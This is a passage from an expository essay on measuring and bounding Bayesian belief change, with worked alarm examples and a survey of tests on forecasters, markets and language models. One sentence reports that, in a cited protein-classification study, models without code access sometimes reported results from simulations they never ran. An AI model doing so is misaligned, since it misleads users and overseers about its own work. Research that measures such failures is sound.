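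Even when the prior is one in a trillion, the same limit allows the probability to rise to about 4.3%. The equation implies that x is at most (B + ln 2)/ln(1/p), so this bound depends on the prior only through its logarithm.

Total variation is no more sensitive to this kind of change. If the probability of the catastrophe rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the total variation distance is 0.001, and a limit of 0.01 would let the probability reach about 1%. The Hellinger distance for the same change is 0.022, and a limit of 0.1 would let the probability reach 2%.

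One of the two measures in the forum post *Probability space has 2 metrics* is the difference in log odds, which reflects how much evidence a change requires. On that scale, a change from one in a million to one in a thousand is about as large as a change from 50% to 99.9%, because both multiply the odds by about 1,000. A measure has to use ratios if it is meant to detect changes in the small probability of a catastrophe.

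### Limits on ratios

If the max-divergence is at most B, no hypothesis has become more than e^B times as probable as before. An event is a set of hypotheses, so the same limit applies to every event. A limit of 1 nat would let the probability of a catastrophe rise from 1 in a million to at most about 2.7 in a million. Raising it to 1 in a thousand would require a max-divergence of at least 6.9 nats.

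The factor also limits expected losses. Relative to the best payoff from running the machine, which is 1, a safe machine loses nothing, a worn one loses 1 and a dangerous one loses 21. The expected loss under the prior is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 21 = 0.30. An update with a max-divergence of ln 6.25 can multiply this by at most 6.25, to 1.875, so the expected payoff of running the machine is at least 1 − 1.875 = −0.875. After the alarm, the expected payoff was −0.625.

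A weakness of max-divergence is that it restricts increases in probability much more tightly than decreases. Suppose a faulty test seems to rule out "dangerous". That hypothesis falls from 0.01 to 0, the other two grow by about 1%, and the max-divergence is 0.01. Total variation and relative entropy are also about 0.01, so an agent could dismiss the danger entirely under a strict limit on any of these measures. Only a measure that also counts the smallest ratio, such as odds-ratio distance, would become infinite.

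Chi-squared divergence falls between the measures that average and those that depend on the extremes. If it is limited to B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that an expected payoff can change by at most √B times the payoff's standard deviation under the prior. For an event with prior probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as the event becomes rarer. A limit of 1 would let the one-in-a-million catastrophe rise to about one in a thousand. This limit is therefore stricter than 1 nat of relative entropy and much looser than 1 nat of max-divergence.

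Sason and Verdú give inequalities that order several of the measures. Relative entropy is never more than ln(1 + chi-squared divergence), which is never more than max-divergence. Max-divergence cannot exceed odds-ratio distance, because the smallest ratio is never above 1. For the alarm, the four values are 0.276, 0.647, 1.833 and 2.197. A limit on odds-ratio distance therefore limits all the others, but under a limit on relative entropy, max-divergence can still be as large as the prior allows.

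### Chan and Darwiche's bound on odds

The computer scientists Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche developed odds-ratio distance for work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. An engineer who adjusts one number in a table may want to know how far the network's answers could shift. Their paper *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2014) shows that the absolute size of the adjustment is a poor guide. In one network, changing a number from 0.02 to 0.036 moved an answer by 0.15, and so did changing another number from 0.01 to 0.005. In another example, an infinitesimal adjustment moved an answer by 0.5. Chan and Darwiche could bound the change in the answer by measuring the adjustment as a relative change in odds.

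Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, state the bound for whole distributions. Let M be the largest ratio of posterior to prior and m the smallest. The probability of an event A can grow by a factor of at most M, and the probability of "not A" can shrink by a factor of no less than m. The odds of A therefore grow by a factor of at most M/m, which is e^d if d is the odds-ratio distance. The same argument with A and "not A" exchanged shows that the odds cannot shrink by more than that factor either. In terms of probability, an event that starts at p ends at no more than

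p e^d / (p(e^d − 1) + 1).

For the alarm, e^d is 9. The odds of danger start at 1 : 99, so they cannot exceed 9 : 99, a probability of 0.083. They rise to 1 : 15, a probability of 0.0625. The odds of "dangerous" against only "safe" grow by the full factor of nine.

Chan and Darwiche use the distance to find the least disruptive way to correct a network. In a fire alarm example, they wanted to lower the probability of tampering, given smoke and people leaving the building, from 2.87% to at most 2.5%. They could change a single number, at a distance of 0.995, or several numbers in the same table, at a distance of 0.445. By their bound, the single change could raise a 50% probability elsewhere in the network to at most 73%, and the joint change could raise it to at most 61%.

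To raise the probability of a fire from about 37% to 80%, a smoke detector's report must be at least about 8.1 times as probable with smoke as without. The odds of a fire then grow by a factor of 6.9, somewhat less than the bound of 8.1, because smoke and fire do not always occur together.

The bound also covers conditional probabilities, which is where it differs most from relative entropy. Chan and Darwiche first claimed that relative entropy cannot be used to bound belief change in this way. In the abstract of the later journal version, *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change*, they mention only "some theoretical properties". The milder wording seems right, because relative entropy does bound the probability of every event, as the 9.5% ceiling shows. But it gives no useful bound on what the agent would believe after learning that something rare had happened.

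Suppose the machine has two possible faults, a leak and a short circuit, each with a probability of one in a million. An update raises the probability of the leak to 1.9 in a million and lowers that of the short circuit to 0.1 in a million. The relative entropy is only about a millionth of a nat, but if the agent later learns that one of the two faults has occurred, it will be 95% sure that it is the leak, rather than 50% sure as it would have been before the update. The odds-ratio distance for this update is ln 19, or about 2.94, which is larger than the distance for the alarm update.

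*The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) instead proposes total variation for Bayesian networks, because relative entropy and odds-ratio distance both depend heavily on small probabilities. These are hard to specify accurately, and errors in them hardly matter in many decisions. Whether this is good advice depends on the stakes. If the worst outcome is a loss of 20 units, an error of 0.001 in its probability changes the expected payoff by 0.02. If the loss is a million units, the same error changes the expected payoff by 1,000. Total variation therefore suits networks that support decisions with moderate stakes. When the stakes are extreme, the objection to measures that depend heavily on small probabilities still has some force, because the prior for a catastrophe may be little more than a guess. If we can't tell whether the prior should be one in a million or one in a billion, we can't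 tell whether a rise to one in a thousand has a max-divergence of 6.9 or 13.8.

Small probabilities also cause trouble in proofs. When q(h)/p(h) is close to 1 for every hypothesis, relative entropy is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, which is easier to work with because the rules of ordinary geometry apply to it. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a forum post on the mathematics of agents, used this approximation in its proof of a theorem about variables that carry nearly the same information, but two readers found a counterexample. The proof had made the relative entropies small by shrinking the probabilities, which did not bring the ratios close to 1. In later counterexamples, with probabilities as low as 10^−91, the error had no upper limit. The error is smaller in the catastrophe example, where four times the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0019, less than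 a third of the true relative entropy of 0.0059 nats.

We can compare the guarantees using the alarm example. Suppose someone knows the prior and the size of the change on one measure, but not the posterior. The table shows the worst case for the probability of "dangerous" and for the expected payoff of running the machine, each calculated separately and exactly.

| Measure | Size of the change | Highest probability of "dangerous" | Lowest expected payoff |
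|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.275 | 0.285 | −5.1 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.239 | 0.182 | −2.9 |
| Relative entropy | 0.276 | 0.150 | −2.2 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.910 | 0.105 | −1.3 |
| Max-divergence | 1.833 | 0.063 | −0.9 |
| Odds-ratio distance | 2.197 | 0.083 | −0.8 |
| Actual result | | 0.063 | −0.6 |

Pinsker's inequality would have put the lowest payoff at −7.1, so much of its looseness comes from bounding total variation first. The two measures based on extreme ratios come closest to the actual result here because the alarm is informative about a hypothesis that was initially improbable. For an event with a prior of 50%, total variation would give a tighter bound. A change of 0.275 could raise the event's probability to at most 77.5%, while an odds-ratio distance of ln 9 would allow 90%.

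### Two agents with the same evidence

All these measures can also compare two agents. Suppose a second, more worried agent gives the three hypotheses prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 but agrees with the first agent about how the alarm works. After an alarm, its probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30.

| Distance between the two agents | Before | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
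| Odds-ratio distance | 2.708 | 2.708 | 2.708 |
| Relative entropy, D(second \|\| first) | 0.348 | 0.478 | 0.179 |
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.175 |

The relative entropy between the agents rises after an alarm and falls after silence, but the odds-ratio distance stays at ln 15. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) gives a short proof. Both agents multiply their probability for each hypothesis by the same likelihood, which cancels when we divide one agent's posterior by the other's. Each agent then divides by its own total, which changes all the ratios by the same factor. That factor cancels when we divide the largest ratio by the smallest. The proof requires likelihoods above zero, since evidence that rules out a hypothesis removes its ratio from the comparison.

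So shared evidence of this kind never brings two Bayesians closer in odds-ratio distance, however much of it they hear. After many alarms, both agents would be almost certain that the machine is dangerous, and their beliefs would hardly differ in total variation. But their odds of "dangerous" against "safe" would still differ by a factor of 15, as they did at the start.

An engineer who knows the correct prior odds to within a factor of two also knows the posterior odds to within a factor of two, after any amount of evidence whose likelihoods are known. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) connects the odds-ratio distance d to total variation through the function tanh(d/4), which is an upper bound on total variation as defined here. For the two agents this bound is 0.59, so no run of alarms and silences can make their probabilities for any event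 differ by more than 0.59. A limit on the relative entropy between their priors would not guarantee this, since later evidence can magnify a disagreement about something rare.

### Whether a measure tracks the value of news

We might also want a measure of belief change to give the value of a piece of news. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) defines this value as the expected payoff of the act that is best under the posterior minus that of the act that was best under the prior, with both calculated under the posterior. After an alarm, stopping the machine has a payoff of 0 and running it has an expected payoff of −0.625, so the alarm is worth 0.625. Silence doesn't change the agent's choice, so it is worth 0. Since an alarm has a probability of 0.144, the average value is 0.144 × 0.625 = 0.09, which equals the agent's expected gain from heeding the alarm.

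Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

- It is zero if belief does not change.
- It is never negative.
- With two sources of evidence, the expected sum of the two changes is the same whichever source the agent consults first.

Total variation fails the last condition. Suppose an agent is 50% sure that a machine is dangerous. A full inspection would settle the matter, and a rough test would move the agent to either 75% or 25%. If the inspection comes first, the total variation is 0.5 and the rough test then adds nothing. If the rough test comes first, it contributes 0.25 and the inspection adds 0.375 on average, because it sometimes contradicts the test. The expected sum is then 0.625 instead of 0.5. An informant paid in proportion to total variation would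 therefore expect to earn more by revealing the rough test first and delaying the inspection. According to Frankel and Kamenica, valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward such delay.

Relative entropy satisfies the condition. In the same example, the expected sum is 0.693 nats in either order. The condition applies to averages over everything the agent might observe, so it holds even though the separate changes from the two alarms did not add up to the total. An excess in other cases balances that shortfall.

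The decision problem behind relative entropy is a forecasting task in which the agent reports a probability for each hypothesis and receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The decision problem behind squared Euclidean distance, the sum of (q(h) − p(h))², is also a forecasting task, but it uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the forecast.

No metric passes, so total variation, Hellinger distance and odds-ratio distance all fail. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. Max-divergence has only the second of these properties, but Frankel and Kamenica show that this is enough for it to fail. They also show that a smooth measure can pass only if its second derivative with respect to the posterior does not depend on the prior. Chi-squared divergence fails because this derivative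 is 2/p(h), where p(h) is the prior.

The valid measures are all Bregman divergences. To build one, we choose a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is certain and whose graph curves downward everywhere. The divergence is the gap, at the posterior, between this graph and its tangent at the prior. Choosing entropy gives relative entropy. The expected change in belief then always equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, even though a single alarm may leave the agent less certain than before. *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences* (Chodrow, 2025) proves the related result that only a Bregman divergence makes the average divergence of a set of points from their mean agree with another standard measure of how much the points vary.

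Relative entropy is the only valid measure of the six in the tables, and the two that best control rare events are not valid. A valid measure equals the value of news in some decision problem, but that may not be the problem the agent faces. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of its stated probability, saying one in a million when the correct probability is one in a thousand lowers its score by only 0.0059 on average, because the event seldom happens. For the same change, the squared Euclidean distance is about 0.000002.

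Suppose instead that the agent can run a machine whose failure would lose it a million units, or stop the machine and lose 10 units. If the probability of failure is one in a million, the expected loss from running the machine is 1 unit, so the agent runs it. News that raises the probability to one in a thousand raises the expected loss to 1,000 units, so the agent stops the machine, and the news is worth 990 units. A measure built from these payoffs would be valid and would register the danger. But it would still be zero if the probability rose only to nine in a million, because the agent would keep running the machine at nine times the original risk.

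## How far evidence can move a Bayesian's beliefs

The measures so far describe a change in belief after it has happened. We can also bound a change beforehand, using what the agent assumes about the evidence. Some of these bounds hold for every possible observation. Others hold on average or with high probability, and these depend on whether we use the agent's own probabilities or those of the process that actually produces the evidence.

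### The spread of the likelihoods

An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the largest likelihood is e^d times the smallest, the odds-ratio distance from prior to posterior is therefore d. In the alarm example, d is 2.197.

Relative entropy can then be at most d²/8. To see why, imagine that the evidence takes effect gradually. We raise each likelihood to a power t that grows from 0 to 1, so that the distribution proportional to p(h) × p(e | h)^t moves smoothly from the prior to the posterior. Let K(t) be the logarithm of the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. Its first derivative is the average log-likelihood under the distribution at t, and its second derivative is the variance of the log-likelihood, V(t). The relative entropy is K′(1) − K(1), and integrating by parts gives

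D(posterior || prior) = ∫ t V(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

The log-likelihoods all lie in an interval of length d, so their variance is at most d²/4, reached when half the probability sits at each end. Multiplying this bound by t and integrating from 0 to 1 gives d²/8, so the relative entropy is at most d²/8.

The alarm changed the agent's beliefs by 0.276 nats, less than the bound of 0.603, because the agent started with 90% of its probability on one hypothesis. If it had started with 0.816 on "safe" and 0.184 on "dangerous", the change would have been 0.567 nats, the most that any prior allows when the likelihoods differ by a factor of nine. Relative entropy also never exceeds the odds-ratio distance d, which is a tighter bound than d²/8 when d is above 8.

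These bounds depend only on the likelihoods the agent uses, so they hold for any prior, even if all the agent's hypotheses are false. But they don't indicate whether its beliefs move toward the truth. If someone had wired the alarm backwards, the agent would move by the same 0.276 nats in the wrong direction. The spreads of independent readings add up, so a small d for each reading doesn't prevent a large change over many readings.

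### Differential privacy

Some systems keep the likelihoods close together by design. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does this for statistics about people. A randomised procedure for publishing results is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record never changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. Suppose a reader already knows everyone else's record. The possible values of the remaining record are the reader's hypotheses, the published result is the evidence, and d is at most ε. Whatever the reader believed before, the odds between any two values of that record change by at most a factor of e^ε, and the reader's beliefs about the record change by at most ε²/8 nats.

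Survey researchers had a simple method of this kind decades earlier. Each respondent gives the true answer to an embarrassing question with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as probable from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. The researchers learn little about any one person, but they can still estimate the proportion of people whose true answer is yes because they know how often people give the opposite answer.

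We can do the same to the alarm with a device that reverses each reading with probability 1/4 before the agent sees it. The likelihoods of a reported alarm become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the ratio of any two could not exceed 3 even if the alarm itself were perfect. After a reported alarm, the agent's probabilities are 0.839, 0.140 and 0.022. Running the machine now has an expected payoff of 0.40, so the agent keeps running it, although an unaltered alarm would have made the agent stop. The device reduces how far a false alarm can mislead the agent, but it weakens true alarms just as much.

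The privacy guarantee weakens over repeated releases because the values of ε add up, so organisations that use the method often set a total budget. If several records are related, as when relatives share a hereditary disease, a reader who doesn't know the other records can learn more about one person than ε suggests. The guarantee also assumes that the reader knows how the procedure works and that the procedure is truly random, so predictable random numbers would break it. It holds even if the reader's prior is badly wrong.

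### What an agent can expect to learn

Before it listens for the alarm, the agent can calculate how much it expects its beliefs to change. An alarm has a probability of 0.144 and would change them by 0.276 nats, while silence has a probability of 0.856 and would change them by 0.017 nats, so the average change is about 0.054 nats. This expected relative entropy is the mutual information between the machine's condition and the reading. It also equals the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, from 0.358 nats to an average of 0.304. Lindley proposed in 1956 that scientists should choose the experiment that maximizes this quantity, and the Bayesian oracle in *From Prompts to Posteriors* chooses its experiments this way.

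Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the reading reduces the agent's uncertainty about the machine's condition by as much, on average, as learning the condition would reduce its uncertainty about the reading. The agent's uncertainty about the reading is 0.412 nats, and knowing the machine's condition would reduce this to 0.358, again a fall of 0.054. A signal with two values has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so it can't carry more information than that on average. A single observation can change the agent's beliefs by much more. The inspector's report that the machine was not safe changed them by 2.303 nats, but the agent had thought such a report improbable.

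The same reasoning limits the expected total change in the agent's beliefs over any number of readings. For each reading, the expected change in beliefs equals the expected drop in entropy. Entropy starts at 0.358 nats and cannot fall below zero, so the expected total change is at most 0.358 nats. The expected change is 0.054 nats from the first reading and 0.044 nats from the second.

If an agent has a limit of 0.2 nats per update, the number of updates it expects to exceed the limit is at most 0.358/0.2, or about 1.8, however long it goes on receiving evidence. An agent that keeps reaching the limit has either had an unlikely run of evidence or started with a poor model. The expected number is calculated from the agent's own prior and likelihoods, though, so the actual number can be higher than 1.8.

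### The martingale property and Ville's inequality

The agent can also forecast the direction of its next change. Its expected posterior for a hypothesis h, averaged over everything it might observe, is

Σ p(e) × p(h | e) = Σ p(h and e) = p(h).

So the expected posterior equals the prior. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. For "dangerous", the calculation is 0.144 × 0.0625 + 0.856 × 0.00117 = 0.01. An agent therefore can't find a test that it expects, on average, to lower its probability of danger. It can easily find one that will probably lower it, because the alarm has an 85.6% chance of staying silent. The 14.4% chance of a larger rise, to 0.0625, balances this small fall.

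The expectation is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. Someone who knows that the machine is dangerous gives an alarm a probability of 0.9, and so expects the agent's probability of danger to rise from 0.01 to 0.056. If the agent's likelihoods are wrong as well, an informed outsider may be able to predict that the agent's beliefs will drift away from the truth.

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst uses the martingale property to argue that people don't form political opinions as standard Bayesians would. He imagines Nathan, who is 50% sure that abortion is wrong, 50% sure that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the claims. Nathan is therefore 50% sure that the claims are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people end up accepting both or rejecting both. If he sees at least a 40% chance of becoming 70% confident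 that both are true, and the same chance of becoming 70% confident that both are false, his expected future confidence that they are either both true or both false is at least 56%, above his current 50%.

One reply is that Nathan should have seen a connection from the start, and Dorst answers it with a more general argument. For a Bayesian, the covariance between two claims now equals the covariance the agent expects to assign them later plus the covariance between the agent's future opinions of them. If Nathan expects his opinions to move together, he must also expect to see the claims as less positively related than he does now, which Dorst finds bizarre. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show what has gone wrong. Nathan may expect his friends to sway him without giving him evidence, in which case he has no reason to adopt his future opinion today. Dorst thinks the drift can be rational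 if people are unsure which opinions are rational.

The martingale property also limits how often an agent can become confident of something it initially considered improbable. Suppose the agent stops taking readings as soon as its probability for a hypothesis reaches c, or after n readings if it never does. Stopping early doesn't change the expected posterior, which still equals the prior, p. The final probability is at least c if the agent reached c, and at least zero otherwise. For every n, the chance of reaching c is therefore at most p/c. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939.

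The agent therefore assigns at most a 0.01/0.5 = 2% chance to its credence in "dangerous" ever reaching 0.5. When its credence first reaches 0.5, the agent considers the machine at least as likely to be dangerous as not, so it assigns at most a 1% chance to both reaching 0.5 and the machine not being dangerous.

The same argument, reversed, limits how often evidence would lead the agent to dismiss a real danger. If the machine is dangerous, the odds against danger form a martingale, because the ratio of any other hypothesis's likelihood to the true one's averages to 1 under a dangerous machine's alarm rates. These odds start at 99 to 1, so the chance that they ever reach 990 to 1 is at most 10%. This bound holds for any prior, although the starting odds depend on it. The agent must have the right alarm rates, for dangerous machines in particular. The bound is fairly tight here. The chance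 of ever reaching 855 to 1 is at most 11.6%, and a single silence at the start, which has a 10% chance, is enough to reach those odds.

Ville's inequality can fail if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose the alarm really sounds 26.75% of the time, a rate between those for safe and worn machines. At this rate, the evidence for "worn" over "safe" cancels out on average, so the ratio of their probabilities wanders without settling. The agent will keep switching between near certainty that the machine is safe and near certainty that it is worn. It forecast at most a 9.1% chance of ever giving "worn" a probability of 0.99, but it is sure to do so eventually. The total change in its beliefs, which it expected to be at most 0.358 nats, grows without limit.

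### The total error of an agent's forecasts

The agent also uses its beliefs to predict the next reading, and we can bound the total error of these predictions. Its probability for any run of readings is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by the prior. It is therefore at least the prior of the true hypothesis times the probability that this hypothesis gives to the run. After any run at all, the agent's total log score is behind that of a forecaster who knew the truth by at most

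−ln p(true hypothesis).

If the machine is dangerous, this bound is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. On average, the shortfall equals the sum over all readings of the relative entropy D(true forecast || agent's forecast), so this sum is also at most 4.6 nats. The agent initially gives an alarm a probability of 0.144 when the true probability is 0.9, which adds 1.43 nats to the sum. The second forecast adds 0.94 nats on average, so the total after two readings is just over half the 4.6-nat limit.

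The bound depends only weakly on the prior. If "dangerous" had started at one in a million, the total would be at most 13.8 nats, three times as much. But the bound requires the agent to average over all the hypotheses. Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, of which 999 each make one wrong prediction, each in a different round. If the agent always follows a single top-ranked hypothesis, then in each of those 999 rounds it may happen to follow the one that is wrong in that round. An agent that averages over them loses at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, in total.

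*Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) gives a more general bound that does not require the true process to be among the agent's hypotheses. Over n observations, the expected average distance between the true one-step forecasts and the agent's is bounded by a function of the relative entropy between the true process and the agent's belief about those observations. The paper applies this bound to how much an agent loses by having to learn while making a sequence of decisions.

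Pinsker's inequality gives a simple bound of this kind. If the total relative entropy is at most 4.6 nats, the average total variation distance over n forecasts is at most √(4.6/(2n)), which is 0.15 for 100 readings and 0.05 for 1,000. The averages here use the true probabilities, so the bound doesn't require the agent to forecast its own future correctly. If the agent's model is misspecified, the total relative entropy grows with the number of readings. For the alarm that sounds 26.75% of the time, it grows by about 0.11 nats per reading, and the agent's average error does not approach zero.

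Even when the true hypothesis has a positive prior, small total error doesn't guarantee small total harm, because one bad forecast may come when a mistake would do the most damage.

### Belief movement and uncertainty

Most of these bounds are hard to test on people, because an observer rarely knows what evidence people saw or how they interpreted it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that needs only a record of someone's changing probabilities for an event. They define the movement from a probability π to a new probability π′ as (π′ − π)², and the uncertainty at π as π(1 − π). Over a series of updates, total movement is the sum of the squared steps, and uncertainty reduction is the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. For a Bayesian, expected total movement equals expected uncertainty reduction.

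The proof takes one line of algebra. Movement minus uncertainty reduction in a single step equals

(2π − 1)(π − π′).

By the martingale property, π − π′ has an expected value of zero whatever the current belief, so the whole expression does too.

The agent's probability that the machine is safe starts at 0.90. An alarm moves it to 0.625, a movement of 0.0756, and silence moves it to 0.946, a movement of 0.0021. The average movement, weighted by the probabilities of alarm and silence, is 0.0127. The uncertainty starts at 0.090 and becomes 0.234 after an alarm or 0.051 after silence, with a weighted average of 0.077. The expected reduction in uncertainty is also 0.0127, the same as the expected movement.

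If a Bayesian eventually learns the truth, their expected total movement equals their initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 for someone who starts at 50%. Movement is never negative, so this person's total has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the real one is closer to 1.31. A single series of beliefs can't be tested in the same way for too little movement, because a Bayesian may have received little evidence along the way.

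Augenblick and Rabin chose squared changes because they are simple and familiar to economists. Relative entropy and Shannon entropy would also work, as they do in calculating mutual information. The test is good at detecting beliefs that tend to return toward 50%. People who overreact to evidence or neglect their prior show too much movement. People who underreact show too little, as do people with a strong confirmation bias, which Augenblick and Rabin model as giving the prior too much weight. But the factor 2π − 1 is zero at 50%, so someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass the test, although that move is perfectly predictable.

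### Tests on people and markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable personal trait. An algorithm's estimates of each team's chance of winning during baseball games from 2006 to 2010 moved slightly too little. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, price movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

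Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a much larger excess of movement in beliefs about pay. They used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks a representative sample of Americans about the best job offer they might receive in the next four months. Respondents assign probabilities to ranges of pay up to three times, four months apart. The data included 5,974 responses from 2,459 people between March 2015 and November 2019. Average movement was 518% of the average reduction in uncertainty. People also changed their beliefs more when an offer was higher than they had expected.

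The test needs full distributions because expected pay alone could not rule out Bayesian updating. An expectation has no fixed scale, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expectations could come from a Bayesian with sufficiently spread-out beliefs. With distributions, the test compares how much the expected value moves with how much the variance falls.

This result doesn't establish that people overreact fivefold. The test assumes that the pay on offer to each person stays roughly the same between surveys, which is why Brown and Chan dropped people who had moved to another state. But a promotion or a new skill could also change expected pay without making anyone more certain. Many answers were also hypothetical, because most respondents had jobs and weren't looking for another.

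Careless answers also inflate movement. If each reported probability contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors add an average of 0.005 to the movement in each step but don't change the average reduction in uncertainty. For the agent's belief in "safe", they would raise movement from 0.0127 to 0.0177, an excess of about 40%. Brown and Chan concluded from simulations that such errors were unlikely to explain the whole result.

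A deeper limitation is that the equality holds on average under the agent's own probabilities, while the data come from the real world. Brown and Chan note that a Bayesian with a wrong prior can fail the test, and that an agent can pass it without following Bayes's rule. A failure therefore shows that the agent's beliefs and the evidence don't fit together, but not whether the prior or the updating is at fault.

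### Tests on language models

Researchers have also tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes an early test from 2024, in which Falck and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the next value in a sequence with its predictions for later ones. The average difference should be zero, but GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B all showed a consistent drift, especially on longer sequences.

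A simpler case is a model that answers the same question repeatedly. Its own answers give it no new information about the world, so its average probabilities should not change. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, reading the probability of each option directly from the model. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with a few answers the model had given separately reduced the drift, as did extra training that rewarded consistency between early and later predictions.

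Calibration sometimes got worse even as drift fell. On one set of common-sense questions, five starting answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, which matched its accuracy when it answered each question once. But the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but does not ensure calibration.

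Other tests measure whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which it then moves. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum and decisions on academic papers. A second model read the reasoning and rated the first model's belief at each step from 0 to 1. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the earlier belief. It should be zero for a Bayesian, and a positive value means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

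In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a score of 0.037, a model starting at 80% tends to move up by about 2 percentage points more in each step than one starting at 20%. This difference is small, but it can build up over a long chain of reasoning. On forecasting questions, models with larger scores also made less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasts instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

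Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found that five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the opposite tendency and overreacted to new data. The models chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and received the results after each round. Akke and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs both from their reasoning and from the experiments they chose. Both the martingale score and Augenblick and Rabin's test showed overreaction, whether or not the prompt included the chemical details. Beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

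Akke and colleagues also corrected both tests for measurement noise. If a belief reading is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, so even a rational agent appears to overreact. This error lowers the martingale score, so it can't explain the positive scores in the earlier study and may have made them look smaller than they were. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues mostly tested how models reason without new outside evidence, while Akke and colleagues gave them new results in every round. Neither study shows that language models have a single bias that one correction would remove.

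Another approach compares each update with the one that Bayes's rule requires. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, propose a coherence score and find that larger and more capable models from five families tend to score higher. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the score, as a correlation between actual and ideal updates, in games with hidden information, and finds that updating is roughly Bayesian at first but gets worse as the game goes on. A correlation can miss under-updating, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score perfectly. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that models approximate Bayesian updating well but convict more often when the evidence comes in an order that tells a coherent story,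 although Bayes's rule gives the same posterior in any order.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on invented protein-classification problems with eight possible classes and known likelihoods, so the correct posterior could be computed. Without a reasoning mode, the models' posteriors soon diverged from the correct one. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the relative entropy between the models' posteriors and the correct ones fell close to zero, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. In a harder version, where the likelihoods had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian only when it could run code. Without code, models set up the problem correctly but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run.

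Training can also bring a model's behaviour closer to Bayes's rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examined models that recommend flights after learning a user's preferences. The trained model made choices about as good as its internal beliefs allowed, but the study concludes that the model was "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

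## Whether an update or a loss of information can be undone

If the alarm turns out to have had a loose wire, the agent needs to reverse the update, and it hardly helps to know that the alarm moved its beliefs by only 0.276 nats. "Recovery" can mean undoing an update, so that the agent returns from its posterior to its prior. It can also mean restoring a distribution after a channel has lost information. A channel is a rule, possibly random, that turns one variable into another, such as a monthly report that puts worn and dangerous machines in the same category. In the logic of belief revision, recovery is a postulate about agents that give up a belief and later accept it again.

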